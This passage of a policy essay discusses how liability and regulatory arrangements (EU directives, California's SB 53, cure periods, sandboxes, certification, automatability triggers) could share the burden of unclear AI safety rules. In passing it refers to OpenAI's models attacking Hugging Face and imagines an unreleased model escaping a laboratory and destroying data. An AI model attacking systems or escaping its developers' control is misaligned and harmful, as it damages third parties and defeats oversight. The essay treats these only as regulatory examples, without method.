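Many of the wrongly accused parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and offered each affected parent at least €30,000. Taxpayers had to fund this compensation, which comes to at least €780 million for 26,000 families. The data protection authority also fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of personal data, or about €106 per family, but none of it went to the parents as compensation.

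The missing standard was only one cause. The tax administration also reclaimed the whole benefit from parents who could not show that they had paid their own small share of the childcare costs, which a limit on the algorithm's error rate would not have prevented. The highest administrative court accepted for years that the law required full repayment, then decided in October 2019 that officials could ask for less. Meanwhile, parents had borne the cost of the harsher reading of an unclear law.

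Just Security points out that when companies write their own standards, the people they assess have no way of knowing it. An injured person therefore needs to be able to obtain a company's documents in court.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The revised Product Liability Directive would not have helped most of these families, because their harms were financial loss and discrimination, and because a tax office assessing benefits is not selling a product. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have reached more cases of this kind. According to a Council of the EU draft of the product directive, the AI Liability Directive would have set common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof in fault-based claims.

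Under the proposed AI Liability Directive, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. If the claimant then proved that the company was at fault, the court would in some circumstances have presumed that the fault influenced the system's output. A job applicant wrongly rejected by screening software, for example, has probably suffered no injury that the product directive covers. Under the proposal, she might have obtained the developer's bias tests and avoided having to prove how a flaw in the training data led to her rejection.

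But she would still have had to prove fault, which is difficult when the duty is unclear. The proposal would have reduced her doubt about the facts much more than about the meaning of the law. A company that refused to hand over evidence would have been presumed to have broken its duty, but one that handed over everything could still have argued that its reading of "appropriate" was right.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told a parliamentary debate in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the proposal but national governments were very reluctant. He said the AI Act and the product directive already covered certain aspects of liability. Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the AI Act, objects that fines can punish a company without compensating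 its victims, and that proving fault and causation remains difficult when AI systems make decisions autonomously.

Socialist and Green members want the proposal back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The Swedish center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

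Van Sparrentak is right that the rules leave a gap around testing. Under the product directive, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an unreleased model escapes from a laboratory and destroys a family's photographs, the developer has a good argument that it did neither. A European company in Hugging Face's position could not claim under the directive at all, because it is not a natural person. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that neither people nor European businesses were fully protected against such experiments.

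### Does liability add a second layer of doubt?

Developers object that liability makes an unclear rule worse. A company may satisfy its regulator and then, after an accident, face a jury that disagrees in hindsight. Juries in different American states can also disagree. The company would have to guess what the rule means and what more a court might later think it should have done.

Insurers have a related problem, because selling more policies does not average out a legal uncertainty that affects all of them. Suppose 200 patients each lose $40,000 because of the same assistant, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If the cases were independent, like 200 coin tosses, the total payout would almost certainly fall between $3.4 million and $4.6 million, and an insurer could set a premium. But if one ruling on "realistic conditions" decides every case, the insurer pays either nothing or $8 million.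 Some insurers prefer to avoid this risk. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion that removed AI-related claims from several kinds of liability policy.

Without liability, however, patients are left with the losses from unclear rules, and they can spread a loss of $40,000 far less easily than an insurer can. An insurer can also question the developer before selling a policy. It might charge less if the developer has a written answer from the regulator, or refuse cover until the developer has tested the product on the customers about whom the rules are unclear.

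Liability also gives the developer a reason to deal with the doubt before anyone is hurt. Suppose testing with less fluent customers costs $2 million and would prevent all 200 injuries. If the developer fears only a $1 million fine, and thinks it has an even chance of being right about the rule, skipping the tests costs it $500,000 on average. If it would also have to compensate the patients when it is wrong, the average cost rises to $4.5 million. The developer will then run the tests, or at least spend a little to ask the regulator first. This follows the reasoning of the cheapest-clarifier test, since the patients could not have removed the doubt at any price. Several US senators from both parties have similarly argued for holding the makers and users of advanced models liable to encourage them to prevent harm, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue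 Hacks*.

*Strict liability*, which makes a company pay for harm whether or not it was careless, would go further. In the example, the developer would expect to pay the full $8 million whatever "realistic conditions" meant, so it would run the tests either way. American law already applies strict liability to uncommon activities, such as blasting, that remain highly dangerous even when done carefully. Porcaro argues that advanced AI belongs among them because nobody can fully remove its risk to digital infrastructure. Courts might disagree because many people use AI, though very few train frontier models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a form of liability for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

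Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. Presumably, a company that has to pay for its customers' accidents would rather run the product itself. The EU's directive partly avoids the open-source problem by exempting open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

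Compensation also depends on the developer having the money. The EU's directive forbids contracts and national laws from capping a manufacturer's liability, but a bankrupt company would still pay little. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public funds. A developer that owns $2 billion but could cause $50 billion of damage has reason to take precautions as though the damage could never exceed $2 billion. Compensation law can shift the burden of an unclear rule from a patient to a company for ordinary injuries, but if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer, victims or taxpayers would bear most of the loss.

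## Which arrangements share the burden?

The patient and the developer in the medication example disagreed over a phrase that somebody could have explained before the assistant went on sale. Legislators and regulators can use several arrangements to get such an explanation earlier, or to divide the loss if it comes late. Under each, someone has to act first and gets some protection in return.

| Arrangement | Who must act first | What the company gets |
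|---|---|---|
| Guidance before a law applies | The regulator | An answer before it has to comply |
| Advisory opinion | A company with a question | No penalty for the conduct it described |
| Disclosed position | A company with a doubtful reading | No penalty if the reading was reasonable |
| Cure period | The regulator, by sending a notice | No penalty if it corrects the problem in time |
| Sandbox | A company that applies for supervised testing | No fines while it follows the agreed plan |
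| Outside verification | A company that submits to a check | A defense in court |
| Clarification before release | A company with an unclear framework | Its own reading counts |
| Automatability trigger | Whoever builds cheap compliance software | No duty until the software exists |

This protection usually means that the public waits longer for a safeguard or gives up a penalty. Companies can also abuse most of these arrangements, some more easily than others.

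### Guidance before a law applies

Curl wants California's officials to settle unclear terms before the state's AI laws take effect. For the law on chatbots and minors, he suggests that the Office of Suicide Prevention publish acceptable error rates. The office should worry more about sexual material that gets through a filter than about harmless requests that the filter blocks, because frustrated users already complain to companies, while minors who asked for the material seldom do.

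Another law, AB 853, will require large platforms to detect and label AI-generated content "to the extent technically feasible". Cropping an image can remove its label, so a platform could argue that detection is no longer feasible. Curl proposes that the Attorney General define how robust a watermark must be and periodically review whether new techniques have become feasible. Companies would then have perhaps 12 to 18 months to adopt any that have.

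With early guidance, companies know what to do and the regulator no longer has to fear a fair-notice defense. But an official can bind companies only if the legislature has given that official power to make rules. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), California's supreme court gave no weight to an agency's written policy on seamen's wages because the agency had skipped the formal process for adopting regulations. Attorney General Rob Bonta could give companies useful notice by announcing when he would sue under SB 53, but a court would not have to agree with him.

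Even the formal process is slow for the definitions that decide whether Airbnb is a frontier developer. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invited suggestions on three definitions until 1 June 2026, and the department must send the legislature its recommendations by 1 January 2027. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, vetoed in 2024, would have been quicker because it had an agency update the definition of a covered model by regulation every year, with the approval of a new board. That would also have let officials widen their own jurisdiction, which is a fair reason for legislators to keep the decision.

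California may find it easier to act now. OpenAI opposed SB 53, but it asked the state to strengthen the law after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

According to the text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule then meets its state reporting duty by doing so, and breaks state law if it doesn't. This option helps developers only if the federal rule is clearer than the state's.

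The main danger of waiting for guidance is that it may not come. In 2022 Congress told a federal agency to specify which cyberattacks the operators of critical infrastructure must report, and postponed the duty until the agency had finished its rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposal for federal AI law, notes that the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled four years later. An industry that dislikes a duty can delay it by asking for more consultation. Legislators can prevent that by fixing a date on which the duty starts, whether or not the guidance is finished.

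### Asking the regulator

General guidance cannot cover every product, so some agencies also answer questions from individual companies. Under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which prohibits bribing foreign officials, a company can describe a planned deal to the Justice Department, which then has 30 days to say whether it would prosecute. A favorable opinion creates a presumption that the deal is lawful. The department also publishes its opinions, so other companies can learn from them. But few companies ask, and the department issued no opinions between late 2014 and August 2020.

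A *no-action letter* is weaker. The agency, or often just its staff, says it does not intend to take action over the conduct described, but courts and private plaintiffs can disagree. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, a no-action letter concerning the law against discriminatory lending. Upstart agreed to share information about its lending decisions. In 2022 it asked the bureau to end the letter so that it could add variables to its model without waiting for the bureau to review them.

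Frontier developers would probably have the same trouble, because they update their models every few months and an opinion covers only the facts the company described. The procedure would suit Airbnb's question much better. The answer to whether Alibaba's computing counts toward Airbnb's total does not change with each update, and it would help every other company that fine-tunes an open-weight model.

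An advisory procedure should also protect a company that asks and gets an unwelcome answer, since otherwise its lawyers will advise it not to ask. The agency could promise not to penalize anything the company did before the answer arrived, as long as the company described the facts fully. A company might abuse that promise by releasing a model first and asking afterwards, so the promise should cover only questions asked before a release.

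If an agency's silence counts as permission, an understaffed agency will unintentionally permit a good deal. The Institute for Security and Technology raises this objection to a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If silence counts as refusal, the agency's backlog holds up the company. When it is unclear whether a duty applies, a reasonable compromise is to let the company proceed without risking a fine while the agency keeps its power to order changes later, but this is too lenient for a model that could help cause a catastrophe.

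### Taking a doubtful position openly

US tax law grades tax positions by how well the law supports them. Suppose a company claims a doubtful deduction that saves it $1 million in tax. If the Internal Revenue Service later defeats the claim, the company owes the $1 million plus interest. If the underpayment is large enough, it also owes a 20% penalty, or $200,000.

The company can avoid the penalty in two ways. The first is to have *substantial authority*, meaning that the statutes, regulations, rulings and court decisions on its side are substantial compared with those against it. The position can be less likely than not to win, and tax lawyers often put the required chance at about 40%. The second is to have a *reasonable basis* for the position and disclose it with the tax return, typically on a special form. Lawyers often put the required chance here at about 20%, and the regulations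 exclude positions that are "merely arguable". Neither option is available for tax shelters, and a lawyer's opinion does not itself count as authority.

The company owes the tax in every case, but it pays a penalty only if it took a very weak position or did not disclose a fairly weak one.

SB 53 could have a similar system. Before releasing its fine-tuned Qwen model, Airbnb would send the Attorney General a short statement giving the definition in dispute, its own reading, the competing reading, and the framework and reports it did not intend to publish. Its reading has at least a reasonable basis, so it would owe no penalty for the time before the state replied. If a court later adopted the state's reading, Airbnb would have to comply from then on. Without the statement, Airbnb would avoid a penalty only if its reading had substantial authority, which is a higher standard. The protection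 from penalties would give companies a reason to tell the state about ambiguities in the law.

The tax system is only a partial model for safety. Repayment with interest leaves the Treasury roughly where it would have been, but nobody can repay the victims of a pathogen. Safety disclosures should therefore come some weeks before a release, so that the state can object. A company that turns out to be wrong should also pay what it saved, such as the $2 million that omitted tests would have cost, even if it owes no penalty. Where a wrong reading could contribute to mass deaths, legislators could exclude the protection altogether, as they did for tax shelters.

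Disclosure can also invite an audit, so companies with weak positions may prefer to stay quiet. The IRS partly dealt with this in 2010 by requiring large corporations to list the uncertain tax positions for which they had set money aside. A legislature could likewise require large developers to list every disputed reading of the rules on which a release depends. Companies might respond by vaguely listing every conceivable doubt, which would hide the important ones. A disclosure should therefore earn protection only if it names the safeguard that the company is leaving out.

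OpenAI's conduct over GPT-5.3-Codex is a harder case. OpenAI publicly disclosed its reading of the Preparedness Framework on the day of release, and that reading probably had a reasonable basis. If the tax rule were copied directly, OpenAI would owe no penalty. But unlike a taxpayer, OpenAI wrote the sentence in dispute and could have amended it. Disclosure on release day should therefore protect a company much more readily when it is interpreting the state's rules than when it is interpreting rules it wrote itself.

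### A chance to fix the problem

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans developing or deploying AI with certain aims, such as encouraging self-harm or unlawful discrimination. The Attorney General must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids a penalty if, within that time, it fixes the violation, confirms this in writing with evidence, and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed.

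A cure period gives a company much the same protection as fair notice, but through a letter instead of a lawsuit. A court can reach a similar result by accepting the regulator's reading and canceling the fine, though only after years of argument. Cure periods suit duties that a company can perform late, such as publishing a missing section of a safety framework, but are much less suitable when people have already been using a model without its safeguards.

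The right to fix a violation without penalty also weakens the reason to comply from the start. Suppose a precaution costs $100,000 a month and the regulator takes 18 months to notice that it is missing. A company that adds the precaution only at the end of a 60-day cure period saves $2 million and pays no fine. This is true whether the company honestly misread the rule or ignored it.

California's consumer privacy law originally had a cure period, which gave companies 30 days to fix a violation after the state notified them. In July 2021, Attorney General Rob Bonta reported that 75% of notified companies had done so. Sephora, a cosmetics retailer, did not. It had let other companies track its customers in exchange for advertising and analytics services. The state considered this a "sale" of personal data, though a shopper might not. Sephora paid $1.2 million in 2022. By then, voters had approved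 a measure that ended the automatic right to cure from 2023.

SB 53 has no cure period. If legislators added one, they could limit it to companies whose reading of the rule was reasonable and to each company's first notice on a given point. They could also require the regulator to publish every notice, with the company's name removed, so that the next developer could not claim the same excuse.

### Sandboxes

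A *regulatory sandbox* lets a company develop and test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Article 57 of the AI Act requires member states to provide them. A company that follows the agreed plan and, in good faith, the authority's guidance cannot be fined for breaching the Act during the tests. It can also receive a report that other authorities must take into account favorably when they judge whether the product complies.

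Suppose a developer of recruitment software does not know what level of accuracy is "appropriate". In a sandbox, it could show the authority its error rates and agree on a target. If another official later thought the target too low, the developer would not owe a fine for the testing period. If the software harmed a job applicant during the tests, the applicant could still claim compensation, because Article 57 leaves liability to third parties in place. This division seems sensible, since the state gives up only its own right to fine the developer.

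The protection extends to other laws only if the authorities responsible for them took part. That may be difficult to arrange. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) counts ten Irish agencies and departments that supervise products under EU laws, and nine more bodies that protect fundamental rights. A company could follow one authority's advice on accuracy, and another could still fine it over personal data. Sandboxes are also of limited use to frontier developers because national authorities run most of them, while the AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

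Sandbox places are scarce, so the authority has to choose which companies get advice that their competitors do not. Those companies may also advertise their participation as though it were official approval. Economists found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering Britain's sandbox for financial companies. Investors evidently valued the reduced uncertainty or the regulator's attention, but the result does not show that the products were safer. Lewis and colleagues argue that the Act should at first serve as a framework for learning what works. By that standard, the main public benefit is the reports that companies leave with, but under Article 57 an authority can publish a report only if the company agrees.

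### Protection from an outside check

SB 53 contains no systematic way to verify that companies comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement therefore depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Another California bill from the same year, SB 813, would have rewarded AI developers for getting certified by private organizations that the Attorney General had approved. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

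The bill resembles an idea from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, described by Gallagher, in which the government sets the outcomes and licensed private bodies compete to develop methods for achieving them. She compares it with financial auditing, where a specialist nonprofit writes the accounting standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A verifier with similar backing could define "appropriate" testing and update the definition every year, which a legislature cannot easily do.

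SB 813 stalled in a Senate committee in May 2025. Later measures, such as the Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill, have mostly made outside checks compulsory instead of rewarding them. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, still listed a stronger system of evaluation and assessment among California's needs.

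A certificate that defeats injury claims can shift losses to the public. If the medication assistant's developer had held one, the 200 patients in the example might have borne their $8 million in losses themselves. A certificate that protected the developer only against fines and punitive damages would preserve the patients' compensation and still give the company a reason to seek certification.

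The verifier's customers are the companies it checks, and experience with privacy seals is discouraging. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices, promised to recheck its customers every year, but in 2014 the Federal Trade Commission charged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times. The economist Benjamin Edelman had earlier found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it, apparently because dubious sites had more to gain from a seal. The same could happen in AI if careless developers were the most eager to get certificates. Having the state assign the verifier, or making the verifier share liability for what it certified, would reduce the risk.

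### Clarifying a framework before release

According to Nolan, The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified its Preparedness Framework before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. A rule based on this argument would let a company rely on its own interpretation only if it had published that interpretation beforehand.

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework, so it could change a safeguard, release a model the next day, and publish the new text four weeks later. It must publish a report on the model by the release date, but the report need only summarize the assessments and other steps taken under the framework. A developer could also argue that it had only clarified the framework, and that a clarification is not a material change. Legislators could close both gaps by requiring developers to publish any change that affects a new model at least two weeks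 before releasing it, and by counting published interpretations as changes.

A company can respond to this rule by promising less, as it can to strict reading of frameworks. OpenAI now designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its framework under SB 53, separate from the Preparedness Framework. This reduces the doubt about which of its promises California can enforce. But the new document promises "appropriate safety mitigations" suited to a model's abilities and, unlike the sentence in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, does not tie particular safeguards to particular risk tiers. Its tiers for loss of control, except those on self-improvement, "remain exploratory and may evolve substantially". It also keeps the phrase "of all severity levels", over which critics and OpenAI later disagreed after the attack on Hugging Face.

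In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a second breach. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's complaint that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not published them for its Astra models. OpenAI might answer that it owes no full assessment against tiers it calls exploratory. A rule requiring clarification before release would have made OpenAI state that position in advance. The public would then have known which assessments were missing, although it still would not have had them.

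### When software does the compliance work

All these arrangements take the cost of complying as given. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI to reduce that cost by running safety evaluations, drafting reports and monitoring for incidents. They say they generally disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, and propose a compromise they call an *automatability trigger*. Legislators would pass a law now that would take effect only once software could do most of the compliance work cheaply.

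O'Keefe and Frazier illustrate this with a hypothetical law against exporting the weights of models that substantially help novices engineer a pathogen. The law would start one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test could identify the models the law covers. In their example, which uses placeholder numbers, the test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and be available to every regulated company for at most $10,000 per model.

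A test with a 1% error rate can still be wrong about many of the models it flags if few models are dangerous. If 10 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the test would catch about 10 and also flag about 10 of the 990 harmless ones, so about half of the flagged models would be safe. The tool is meant to produce a summary for human review, which would help developers of flagged models contest the result.

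As the paper concedes, the public bears the risk that the danger arrives before the tool does. That is a serious worry for catastrophic risks, because METR has found that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure. A trigger that requires a reliable test might never be met for the models that most need the law. The companies best able to build the test may also prefer to avoid the duty. Setting a date after which the law would apply with or without the tool would deal with both problems reasonably well. The paper also suggests subsidies and prizes for toolmakers.

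Cheaper compliance mostly does not make a rule clearer. Software could run the 30,000 tests in the nerve agent example overnight, but it could not decide what safety margin is "appropriate", because that is a choice about how much risk the public should accept. Cheaper compliance may even weaken the case for clarifying a rule. In the example based on Kaplow's argument, a $3 million test saved each company $180,000, so it paid for itself after 17 companies used it. If AI cut companies' costs by 80% both with and without the test, the saving would fall to $36,000, and 84 companies would have to use the test before it paid for itself.

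The trigger does force some clarity, though, because nobody can calculate how often a test wrongly flags a model without first deciding which models the law covers. The government would have to settle that before the duty began. The paper does not present this as a benefit, but it may be the proposal's best feature when a rule is unclear.

They also suggest that companies which properly use approved software could face fewer inspections, or be presumed compliant, as companies that follow harmonised standards are in Europe. A company that fed the software misleading information would lose this protection. The arrangement works only if the software applies the regulator's reading of the law. If each company picked a tool that applied its own reading, companies could choose whichever reading was cheapest to follow and still be protected.

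O'Keefe and Frazier imagine companies' systems sending questions to a regulator's AI system, which would answer almost instantly and keep the details from human officials unless a dispute arose. This could remove much of the delay that makes advisory opinions unattractive. But in *Heckler v. Community Health Services*, a provider that had relied on wrong advice from the government's contractor still had to repay the government. A court might treat an AI system's answer the same way unless the legislature had made such answers binding on the government.
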